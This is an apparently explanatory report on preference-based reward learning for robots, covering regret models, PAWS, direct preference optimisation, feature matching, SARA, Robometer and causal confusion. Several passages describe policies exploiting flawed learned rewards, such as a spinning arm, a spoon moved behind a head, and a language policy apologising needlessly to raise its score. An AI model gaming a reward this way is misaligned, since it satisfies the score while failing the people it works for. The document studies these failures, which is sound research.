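When outcomes depend on chance, the full version of regret scores each action by its average result, so luck doesn't affect the score. The unreliable lift, for example, averages −4.5 but sometimes takes six minutes. An expert who judges outcomes prefers a trip along A, at −5, to a six-minute lift trip, at −6, while one who judges decisions always prefers the lift. The second expert's labels, even without noise, are therefore enough to tell whether the lift is the better choice, but a ranking of single trips is not.

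Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret always determine which policies are optimal, while labels based on partial return sometimes don't. For example, if we add 2 points to every minute, each minute of walking earns +1 instead of −1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences don't change, but the robot now does best by never arriving. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks.

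To see which model fits real people, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards given in dollars, then asked them to compare segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the participants' actual choices. Regret fits better than partial return, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained.

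The regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often when there were few labels, though both models always produced them with larger sets. This comparison gave partial return an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of labels only to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model produced policies that performed worse than moving at random.

The regret model assumes that the labeller can recognise optimal behaviour. This is more plausible for an expert than for a contractor who has read only a brief description of the task, so the better model may depend on who is labelling.

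### Which moment earned the preference

A segment's regret is also a sum over its steps, so the same network and loss can fit it. The network then estimates each action's *advantage*, which is zero for the best available action and negative for worse ones. With either model, the labels constrain only each segment's total.

Suppose the robot spills in the fourth minute of a ten-minute clip and the expert marks the clip as worse. The fitted reward can be −4 for the fourth minute, −0.4 for every minute, or −4 for the ninth minute, when nothing went wrong. All three have the same total, so they give the same loss. Ordinary reinforcement learning then uses the rewards one step at a time, so it may discourage the wrong action.

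Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, describe this as a mismatch between how researchers train the learned score and how they use it. In their method, both happen on whole segments. It fits advantages to the comparisons in the usual way, adds them up over each recorded segment, and gives the segment a weight of

exp(total advantage / λ)

The policy then learns to repeat the actions in the recordings, and segments with larger weights count for more. A smaller λ gives segments with lower totals less weight relative to the others. If two segments have totals of 0 and −2, the first has a weight of 1, and the second has a weight of 0.14 when λ is 1 or 0.82 when λ is 10. For the robot-arm tasks, Taranovic and colleagues chose λ so that about 10% of the segments effectively contributed to the policy.

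They tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or inserting a peg. The recordings came from four policies of different skill, and a strong policy played the expert and supplied the labels. The average success rates were:

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 51.6% | 78.2% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
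| Inverse preference learning | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |

Preference Transformer learns a reward that weights some steps more than others, while contrastive preference learning and inverse preference learning don't learn a separate reward. Behavioural cloning copies recorded actions.

The best evidence for the mismatch is a test that changed only the policy update. With 500 comparisons, success fell from 78% to between 63% and 67% when the update used the learned advantages one step at a time. Shortening the update's segments from 64 steps to 8, with the same learned advantages, lowered success from 78.2% to 64.3%.

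Taranovic and colleagues also compared the learned policies with the expert more directly. They ranked segments by how likely the expert policy was to produce the actions in them, did the same for each learned policy, and computed the correlation between the expert's ranking and each learned policy's. The correlation was 0.22 for PAWS and 0.05 for the step-by-step version. PAWS is clearly better, but 0.22 is low. A policy that succeeds on most attempts can still differ from the expert in which actions it makes likely.

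Ten people then supplied 50 comparisons each for two of the tasks. On door opening, one version of PAWS reached 86% against 77% for Preference Transformer, but on button pressing the gap was only about two points. PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight, which works when each recording shows steady skill, as these did, but works less well when a good recording includes one bad mistake.

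Verma and Metcalf (2024) tried to resolve the ambiguity itself. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained a network to predict what happens next in a trajectory, then spread the learned reward over the steps in proportion to how much the network used each one. On simulated robot-arm tasks, their policies earned 20% more true reward on average than those of earlier methods. This approach relies on a guess that the steps most useful for prediction are also the ones people notice when they judge.

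Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, kept the per-step rewards but changed how the policy learns from them. The usual accuracy guarantee for a learned reward covers differences between whole trajectories, so they fit the estimates of future reward to those differences too. This worked substantially better for learning from preferences than the standard step-by-step loss.

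### Which pairs to ask about

Labels take people time to produce, so a common rule is to ask about pairs on which several copies of the reward network disagree, since those labels seem likely to improve the learned reward most. Christiano and colleagues used this rule and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. Many methods save training time by keeping old recordings of the agent's behavior and drawing pairs for comparison from the whole collection. In a simple test in which an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal, most of the pairs chosen at random or by disagreement showed places the current policy no longer visited. A robot deciding between A and B learns little from a comparison of two half-hour detours it took on its first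 day, even if that comparison makes the learned reward more accurate overall.

The remedy is to draw pairs only from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. Hu and colleagues also took half of the policy's training data from those trajectories, so that the policy trained on behaviour the recent labels covered. On six simulated walking and running tasks, this approach clearly beat two established methods given the same number of labels, and it also helped on three robot-arm tasks. Performance got worse when they drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from the full history. Methods that always learn from fresh trajectories don't have this problem, but they need far more interaction with the environment.

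This advice works against the variety that helps a reward transfer to a second building. Recent trajectories give the robot a reward that is accurate near its current behaviour, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may differ from the true one. Their tests kept the same environment throughout and used a program that chose labels from the true reward, so they don't show how well such a reward would work elsewhere.

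### Who labels, and on what scale

Labellers can be wrong in two ways. *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) separates them by describing a labeller's competence with two numbers. One is the reliability β from the general choice formula, and the other measures how well the labeller knows the true reward.

More labels help with the first weakness but not the second. A distracted rater who knows that a spill carries a 4-minute penalty will pick B over A more often than not, so the errors average out over many labels. A careful rater who thinks the spill penalty is 1.5 minutes gives A a total penalty of 2.5 and B a penalty of 3, so they pick A almost every time. A thousand such labels only strengthen the evidence for a policy that spills the coffee. Agnihotri and colleagues start with labels from a rater of limited competence and add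 systematic exploration with new comparisons. They prove a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one.

Even a perfect rater may find it hard to say which of two attempts is better overall. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move toast onto a plate with a spatula. In one attempt it picks the toast up with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People may choose differently depending on which fault they have in mind.

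Torne and colleagues let the annotators name the qualities that matter, such as speed, hygiene or care, and compare the two attempts on each. One reward model takes the name of a quality along with the recording and returns a score for that quality. The policy then learns which actions go with which scores, and at test time the user asks for actions that go with high scores. For the toast task, annotators gave 1,477 labels on 295 pairs and used 41 different names for the qualities.

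On four real robot tasks, the method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points. The simulated results were less even. In putting objects in containers, it succeeded 84% of the time, against 79% for single overall labels with the same number of comparisons, a gap within the margin of error. In placing a nut on a peg, it completed 1.19 placements per unit of time, against 0.73. The recordings for that task included fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right, and the policy learned to place the nut quickly on the right.

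Each label took about half as long as an overall preference, because the annotator watches a pair of videos once and answers several questions about it. But the toast task had about five labels per pair, so if the same saving applied there, labelling each pair took about two and a half times as long as giving one overall preference.

Separate labels also omit how the expert weighs one quality against another, which overall labels reflect. In the cup problem, the expert would say that A is faster and B is drier, but only an overall preference for B would show that a spill is worse than two extra minutes. Torne and colleagues leave the choice of target scores to the user and list automating it as future work. This suits someone who wants to steer the robot, but not someone who wants it to make the same trade-offs as the expert, because the robot hasn't learned that part of the expert's judgement.

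### Skipping the separate reward

All the methods described so far fit a score first and then train a policy on it, but several newer ones fit the policy directly to the labels. The best known is direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sets out the derivation.

Start with the usual goal for a language model: earn a high reward r without drifting far from a reference policy, the model as it was before this training. For answers y drawn from the policy π, we maximise the average of

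r(y) − λ × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where a larger λ means a stronger pull back to the reference. The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = λ × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + λ × log Z

Substituting this into the goal gives λ × log Z minus λ times the average of log(π(y) / π*(y)). That average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from π*. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two are the same, so π* is the best choice.

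The expression for r is also the useful substitution. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

P(1 over 2) = logistic(λ × log(π(1) / π_ref(1)) − λ × log(π(2) / π_ref(2)))

The policy is now the only unknown, so we can minimise the same cross-entropy loss as before by adjusting the policy's probabilities instead of a reward.

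Suppose only routes A and B are open, and the learner has correctly learned that B is worth 2 points more than A. With λ = 1 and a reference policy that takes each route half the time, the best policy takes B on 88% of trips. If the reference policy takes A 90% of the time, the best policy takes B on only 45%. Halving λ raises these figures to 98% and 86%. A policy can therefore fit the expert's labels perfectly and still take the worse route on most trips, because the reference policy favored that route. Reinforcement learning with the same penalty would produce the same policy.

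A robot makes many choices in a row, so it needs a method that handles sequences. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) uses Q, the total reward to expect after taking an action in a state, which reinforcement learning already estimates. For a fixed policy, the reward for a step is Q minus the discounted value expected from the next state. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula lets the preference labels train Q directly. The method alternates between training Q and improving the policy. It also needs a penalty on large rewards. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes Q but not the predicted preferences, so Q could keep growing without the penalty. With a single choice instead of a sequence, the method reduces to direct preference optimisation.

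Contrastive preference learning starts from the regret model instead. In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied behaviour, an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the best policy. Replacing advantages with log-probabilities gives

P(1 over 2) = logistic(λ × (sum of log π in 1 − sum of log π in 2))

so the policy learns to make the actions in preferred segments more likely than those in rejected ones.

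According to Raheja and Pochhi, the standard procedure makes two approximations. It turns comparisons into a score for each answer, and it uses a reward model to score answers unlike those the model was fitted to. Direct preference optimisation removes the second but keeps the first, so any error in the Bradley-Terry assumption remains, as does the problem of raters with the wrong priorities. Although there is no separate reward model, the policy itself still has to generalise to situations that no label covers.

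For robots, it also remains unclear which moment in a segment led to the preference, because the labels still constrain only sums over segments. This may partly explain why both direct methods did worse than PAWS and Preference Transformer in the tests by Taranovic and colleagues. With only 50 comparisons, the direct methods also did worse than behavioural cloning.

Direct methods can also overfit in a way the derivation doesn't show. If every label in the data ranks B above A, the loss keeps falling as the probability of A goes to zero, whatever λ is. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the pull towards the reference holds at the ideal solution but doesn't restrain the policy during training.

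A method that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons can't discover good answers that are missing from that set. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that such methods need data covering whatever any policy might produce, while reinforcement learning that generates its own answers needs data covering only what the best policy produces. Some researchers therefore run direct preference optimisation in rounds and collect new labels on the current policy's answers in each one.

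## Choosing the features in which behaviour is compared

The methods in the previous section learn from labels on individual segments. Other methods compare the robot's overall behaviour with the expert's by turning both into lists of numbers and measuring the distance between them. Whether a small distance means similar behaviour depends on the feature map that produces the numbers. For a robot with a camera, that map is often a neural network, whose output researchers call an *embedding*.

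### Why matching the features is enough

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of k features, each between 0 and 1, and that the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1. They show that if a policy's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value differs from the expert's by at most ε.

The proof is short. Value is the weighted sum of the feature expectations, so

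value of policy − value of expert = w · μ − w · μ_E = w · (μ − μ_E)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of such a sum is at most the length of one list times the length of the other. The length of w is at most 1 and the length of μ − μ_E is at most ε, so the difference is at most ε.

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) bound the difference in value without using Cauchy-Schwarz. If no weight is larger than 1, each feature adds at most its own gap to that difference, so the total is at most the sum of the gaps.

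Under this bound, a policy that closely matches the expert's features can't do much worse or much better than the expert.

### Finding a match without knowing the weights

Abbeel and Ng give two versions of their algorithm. The simpler one keeps a running point m in feature space:

1. Start with any policy, and set m to its feature expectations.
2. Set the reward weights to μ_E − m, which rewards whatever the expert has more of.
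3. If the length of μ_E − m is at most ε, stop.
4. Find the best policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, and compute its feature expectations.
5. Move m to the point closest to μ_E on the line between m and the new policy's feature expectations. Go back to step 2.

The result is a mixture of the policies found along the way. The robot picks one of them at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that make its average features equal m.

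Suppose the robot starts with route A, so m is (1, 1), while the expert's features are (3, 0). The difference is (2, −1), so the first guess at the reward gives 2 points per minute and subtracts 1 per spill. The best route under that guess is C, the slowest. The closest point to (3, 0) on the line from (1, 1) to (6, 0) is about (3.12, 0.58), so the new weights are about −0.12 per minute and −0.58 per spill. Now B and D are the best routes. Both match the expert's features exactly, so the algorithm stops.

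The algorithm can match the expert without recovering the expert's true reward. In the last reward it used, a spill is five times as bad as a minute, whereas in the expert's it is four times as bad.

### When nobody records the spills

Now suppose the robot records only minutes. It starts again with route A, which takes 1 minute, while the expert averages 3. The first guess rewards extra minutes, so the robot finds route C, which takes 6. Since 3 lies on the line from 1 to 6, the algorithm stops with a perfect match and outputs a policy that takes A on 60% of trips and C on the other 40%.

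This is the policy from the start of the report that earns −5.4, compared with the expert's −3. More demonstrations wouldn't help, since the expert's average would still be 3 minutes. Choosing by hand among the policies the algorithm found wouldn't help either, because A and C are both worse than the expert.

Recording spills as well puts the mixture at (3, 0.6), which is 0.6 spills away from the expert. At 4 points per spill, this difference accounts for the whole shortfall of 2.4 points. The algorithm would then continue and find B or D.

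### What to keep and what to drop

One could try to avoid this problem by recording everything, but each extra feature is another average to estimate from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that it is enough to have

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

demonstrations, where γ is the discount factor and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With 15 features, ε(1 − γ) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations, and with 30 features to about 42,500. These are worst-case figures, and practice can be far kinder. In a driving simulator with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles. The "nice" driver never hit another car and spent 60% of the time in the right lane, and the learned policy almost never hit one and also spent 60% of its time there. The match was looser for a "nasty" driver who tried to hit other cars. That driver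 spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the policy only 32%, though they spent similar amounts of time in collisions, 12% and 13%.

In a separate grid-world test with 64 features, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng told it which features affected the reward.

An irrelevant feature can also lead to worse behaviour. Suppose routes B and C have blue carpets, and the feature map adds a third number, 5 for blue carpet and 0 for any other. The expert's list is then (3, 0, 5). If B closes for repairs, C is 3 away from the expert's list and D is 5 away, so a robot that minimises distance takes C, the six-minute route, even though D is as good as B. The size of the number matters here too, because the robot would choose D if blue carpet counted as 1.

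A good feature map for a value match separates any two trips that the expert would score differently and gives similar feature lists to trips that the expert would score the same. For a trajectory match, the map must also record which side of the building each trip passes.

### Learning features from the environment

For many robots, nobody can write down a complete list of features. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns the features while the policy trains. It sets the reward weights as in step 2 above, to the expert's average features minus the robot's. But instead of solving a full reinforcement learning problem each time, it makes one small improvement to the policy and recomputes the difference.

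To do this, they train a network to predict *successor features*, the total of each feature that the robot can expect after taking a given action. For example, at the junction where route B begins, the successor features of turning towards B are 3 minutes and 0 spills. Multiplying each prediction by its reward weight and adding the results gives the value of the action.

The features come from a separate task that needs no labels. Jain and colleagues compared six ways of producing them on ten simulated walking and running tasks, with one demonstration each and no record of the expert's actions. The best features overall came from a network that compresses a state into a few numbers, then uses them and the robot's action to predict the next state. Features that help to guess which action the robot took worked about as well as these for a two-legged walker and a cheetah, but poorly for a four-legged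 robot. A random, untrained network showed the opposite pattern. With the best features, the method scored 16% higher on average than its competitors.

This procedure does not guarantee that the features include what the expert cares about, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can generally ensure this without extra information. Predicting the next state probably yields good features when the reward depends on speed and posture, as it does for a running robot. It is less promising when the expert cares about something that hardly affects the robot's movement, such as spilling a few drops of coffee on the carpet.

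Another approach, Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the robot's, and rewards the robot when its behaviour is classified as the expert's. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) applies this method to a table-top game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the peg got further from the ball, so it had learned a real habit of the expert's, but the robot still played poorly. The discriminator judged one moment at a time, so it could learn where the expert tends to be but not how a shot develops.

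### Similarity to preferred behaviour as a reward

With an embedding, a robot can also use comparisons without fitting a Bradley-Terry reward. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, describe a method called SARA that rewards behaviour for resembling what people preferred. It works as follows:

1. Take the labelled pairs apart, and put the winners in one pile and the losers in another. Segments from tied pairs go in both.
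2. Turn each segment into a vector with a neural network.
3. Split each pile at random into two halves, and let a second network summarise each half as one vector.
4. Train both networks so that the two preferred vectors point in similar directions and away from the non-preferred ones. Reshuffle the halves in every pass through the data.
5. Summarise the whole preferred pile as a single vector and freeze it.
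6. At each moment, reward the robot with the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector for its trajectory so far.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores length, so it would work badly on the raw cup features. Route C, at (6, 0), points in the same direction as B, at (3, 0), so their similarity would be 1. SARA can use cosine similarity because training separates the two piles by direction.

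SARA aims to cope with wrong labels. One wrong label on an obvious pair can distort a Bradley-Terry fit. In SARA, a bad segment mislabelled as preferred has little in common with the other preferred segments, so it has less influence on the summary.

Rajaram and colleagues tested this with human preferences on simulated control tasks, after flipping some of the labels at random. The table shows their average results over four locomotion tasks and two kitchen tasks, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The denoising version of Preference Transformer leaves out the labels that fit worst during training. Direct preference-based policy optimisation does not learn a separate reward.

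| Labels flipped | SARA | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer with denoising | Direct preference-based policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 |

With clean labels, SARA has almost no advantage over Preference Transformer, and the direct method beat SARA by 108 to 80 on one hopping task. SARA's advantage over Preference Transformer appears when 20% of the labels are flipped. This advantage seems to come from grouping the segments. When Rajaram and colleagues contrasted individual segments instead of halves of piles and then fitted a Bradley-Terry reward, the score on another hopping task with 10% of labels flipped fell from 84 to 65.

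Random label flips are the easiest errors for SARA to handle because they follow no common pattern. But if every labeller underrates spills, as the careful rater in the previous section did, trips with spills will dominate the preferred set and SARA will treat them as the consensus.

Separating the pairs also loses information. Suppose the expert prefers A to C in nine comparisons and B to A in one. The preferred pile then holds nine copies of A and one of B, so its summary is probably close to A, the route with the spill. A Bradley-Terry fit would still rank B first, because the expert preferred B to A.

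### Encoders trained on other images

Training an encoder from scratch takes data, so many researchers start with one already trained on large collections of images or video. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) describes several examples. VIP learns an embedding in which the distance to a picture of the goal can serve as a reward, and RoboCLIP compares the robot's video with a demonstration or a written description. The paper's own method reuses the encoder inside the robot's policy and compares the current image with the final images of successful demonstrations.

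A reward based on distance in a feature space can favour behaviour that looks familiar over behaviour that completes the task. *DistAL* (2026) gives a robot more reward the closer its camera image is to images from its training data. According to the paper, a robot could earn this reward by staying in familiar early states and never finishing, and a good recovery from a mistake may look unfamiliar and lose reward. *DistAL* therefore adds a large penalty for failing the task.

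*SRPO* (2025) measures distance to clusters of successful trajectories. It reports that general-purpose encoders such as ImageBind give rewards that fluctuate even when the robot makes steady progress. Training on these rewards would discourage some good actions and encourage some bad ones.

No encoder is best for every task. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) compared pretrained encoders in four sets of robot tasks and found that their ranking changed between sets. Large models such as CLIP and DINOv2 did worse in a simulator whose images don't look like photographs. The study used the encoders to process a policy's input, not to compute a reward, but a reward also needs an encoder that represents the relevant objects.

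### Using comparisons to change the embedding

An encoder trained on other people's images has no information about what this particular expert cares about. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, spend the expert's comparisons on correcting the encoder instead of fitting a reward. The expert ranks three videos. If video 1 is best and video 3 is worst, training moves video 2 closer to video 1 than video 3 is, using a Bradley-Terry formula on distances:

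P(2 is closer to 1 than 3 is) = logistic(d₁₃ − d₁₂)

Here d₁₂ is the distance between videos 1 and 2, and d₁₃ is the distance between videos 1 and 3. The method measures these distances using optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to the frames of the other so that the total difference between their embeddings is as small as possible. Once the encoder is trained, each frame of the robot's behaviour receives a higher reward the better it matches a frame in an expert's video. The method therefore needs a few demonstrations as well as the rankings.

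In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. When the encoder was corrected with 150 rankings from a simulated expert, a policy trained on the frame-matching reward succeeded about 70% of the time, as often as one trained on the true reward. Policies trained on the same reward with uncorrected encoders succeeded only about 10% of the time, as did a policy trained on a standard preference model that used the same 150 rankings. Tian and colleagues found that this model's reward depended on the robot arm and the background instead of the objects. In a simpler pushing task, another reward went up whenever the scene looked more like the goal, even when the robot pushed an object through an area the expert wanted it to avoid.

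An extended version of the work, by Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, moved to a real robot with real human rankings. The starting policy could already do the tasks but did them in ways the user disliked, such as crushing a bag of chips. The researchers trained the encoder on 20 rankings per task, used it to generate 200 more, and updated the policy with direct preference optimisation. The table gives the share of 15 attempts that the user judged good:

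| Task | Starting policy | Corrected encoder, 20 rankings | Standard preference model, 20 rankings | Standard preference model, 60 rankings | 100 rankings, all by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up cup by handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Place fork in bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pick up chips by edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts out of 15, but the gain over a standard preference model with the same 20 rankings is at least 0.3 on every task.

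The frame matching ignores the order of the frames, so a video perfectly matches the same video played backwards. An encoder that processes each image separately can't correct this. For example, a robot that picks up a cup may produce much the same images as one that puts it down, so the matching could fail to tell them apart.

### One reward model for many robots

Each of the embeddings described so far serves one task or a few. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a single reward model on more than a million videos from 21 types of robot and from people. It starts from a model that already handles images and text. Given a video and a written instruction, the reward model estimates for each frame how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and whether the task is complete. During training it also learns to predict which of two videos shows the instruction carried out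 better.

For an expert video, the target for progress is the share of the video that has passed, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. This doesn't work for failures, where progress may stop or reverse, so Robometer learns from them by comparing pairs of videos. The researchers label the pairs automatically, preferring a success to a failure, a video of the right task to one of a different task, and a normal video to one that partly runs backwards.

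Liang and colleagues measured how well Robometer's final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1, using robots and scenes that weren't in its training data. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding pairs that contained no failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and adding the failures raised it to 0.64. The best earlier model, RoboReward, reached 0.50. A test on successful attempts alone would have missed most of the difference between the three versions of Robometer, because they all tracked progress in those videos almost equally well, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.95.

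*Rewarding DINO* (2026) gives a reason failures matter so much for training policies. Early in reinforcement learning, a robot behaves nothing like an expert, so a reward model trained only on expert behaviour has to score behaviour that its training data doesn't cover.

On a real robot arm, 45 minutes or less of training with Robometer's reward raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. Liang and colleagues explain that RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the arm picked up the wrong object.

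Robometer's reward can cause that problem too. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot working with a drawer succeeded in 13 of 120 trials before reinforcement learning and ended with the wrong object in 10. After training on Robometer's reward, it succeeded in 21 but ended with the wrong object in 29. Training on a modified reward, which the paper calls "re-rendered", gave 22 successes and 13 wrong objects. The original reward evidently did not distinguish the right object from the wrong one well enough to prevent the increase in wrong objects during training.

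Even a perfect version of Robometer would leave out much of an expert's judgement. Its pairs rank attempts by how well they complete the task, so they don't show which of two successful attempts a particular person would prefer. Liang and colleagues also note that Robometer can't sense forces, so it may not detect a weak grip until the object falls.

### Hand-designed or learned

A person can read a hand-designed list and notice that spills are missing. The weights are often readable too. For the "nice" driver, Abbeel and Ng found weights that penalised collisions and favoured the right lane. If a task depends on a few things that sensors can measure, a short hand-designed list is probably the better choice, because it needs little data and the guarantee applies directly.

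Learned features are more useful when the expert's standard is hard to put into numbers, as with how to hold a bag of chips. Since nobody can read an embedding, the practical way to check it is to test it on pairs of behaviours known to be similar or different. A dry trip and a wet one of the same length should be far apart, and routes B and D should be close together unless the side of the building matters. The results above suggest that these pairs should include plenty of bad behaviour.

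Hand-chosen and learned features can also be used together. *KlaskTron-IL* suggests examining a discriminator to find features worth writing into a reward by hand, even when the discriminator trains a poor policy. Rajaram and colleagues point out that a similarity reward can be added to a known task reward. The coffee robot could then learn from an embedding how the expert likes the cup held, while a sensor under the cup counts spills.

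## How an accurate preference model can produce the wrong behaviour

Researchers usually test a preference model on comparisons kept out of training, but these show much the same kinds of behaviour as the training data. Even if the model predicts 97 of every 100 labels correctly, it may misjudge other kinds of behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains the policy towards whatever the model scores highest, which may be behaviour that appeared in none of the comparisons. Researchers call this difference between the behaviour a model learned from and the behaviour it has to score *distribution shift*.

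### Three robots with accurate rewards

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how severe this problem can be in three simulated robot-arm tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In the second task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, it scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each task's programmed reward served as the true reward.

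The researchers trained an expert on the true reward, then made it act at random on 0% to 100% of its steps. This gave them 324 trajectories, ranging from expert to useless. A program compared every pair and always picked the trajectory with more true reward, which produced 52,326 labels. The researchers trained a neural network to learn a reward from these labels, then trained a policy on that reward for a million steps. They gave another policy the same amount of training on the true reward. The accuracy figures come from 1,770 comparisons among 60 new trajectories.

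| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The failures came from the learned reward rather than from poor training. If the learned reward had been sound and reinforcement learning had failed to maximise it, the policy trained on the true reward, which does the task well, should have scored higher under the learned reward than the policy that failed. It scored lower in all three tasks: 3.4 against 45.0 in Reacher, 124 against 277 in feeding, and 10.3 against 16.6 in scratching.

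The same check gave a different result for a simulated running cheetah. Under the reward learned from the largest set of labels, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816, while the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191, so the problem was mainly in the reinforcement learning. The cheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs, so there was little for the network to get wrong.

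Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 labels to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but more labels did little for the other two tasks. Success at scratching was zero with the smallest set and 1.3% with the largest, though the preference model's test accuracy rose from 87% to 93%.

### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

Reacher's true reward depends on the distance between the arm's tip and the target, with a small penalty for effort. The policy trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun it very fast. Yet the same learned reward correctly ranked trajectories with a folded arm below successful reaches.

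In the training data, fast-moving arms had slightly more reward on average, so the network mistakenly gave speed a small positive weight. At ordinary speeds, this error changes almost no rankings and barely lowers test accuracy. Spinning raises the speed far above anything in the data, and the weight multiplied by that speed then exceeds everything else in the predicted reward.

In the feeding task, the network had to learn that the spoon should be close to the mouth. Nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. If the mouth is at position 0 and positions in front of the face are negative, a spoon moving in passes −10, −5 and 0. A reward equal to minus the distance from the mouth is −10, −5 and 0 at these points, and so is a reward equal to the position, so comparing these approaches cannot distinguish the two rewards. At position +10, behind the person's head, the first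 reward is −10 and the second is +10. The network learned something close to the second, and the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the head and past it.

These are cases of *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on a cue that accompanies good behaviour in the data but does not make that behaviour good. The scratching robot had a similar problem because its learned reward put weight on the movement of two joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

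Preference models for language can also pick up such cues. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy trained on it could raise its score by apologising when it had nothing to apologise for.

### Distractors, wrong labels and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues then varied the set-up to see what makes the confusion worse. In the Reacher task, the network received joint angles and speeds as inputs, although the true reward ignores them. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of these distractors the researchers removed. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the network had learned the wrong relationship between the reward and one of its real causes, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

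Wrong labels also made the policies much worse, even though the learned rewards' test accuracy stayed high. The researchers tried simulated judges who chose according to Bradley-Terry odds, gave less weight to the earlier parts of a trajectory, skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, or picked the wrong attempt 10% of the time. With the Bradley-Terry judge, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. One learned reward with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

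A judge's mistakes helped to reveal the size of each penalty in the cup problem, which had the right features, unlimited labels and only two unknown numbers. A network with dozens of inputs and a limited set of labels can fit such mistakes in many more ways.

For the feeding task, Tien and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent. On behaviour like the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the reward learned from clean labels (0.165). On the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced, the noisy-label reward was further away (0.164) than the clean-label reward (0.130). A researcher who compared the two only on behaviour like the training data would have picked the worse reward.

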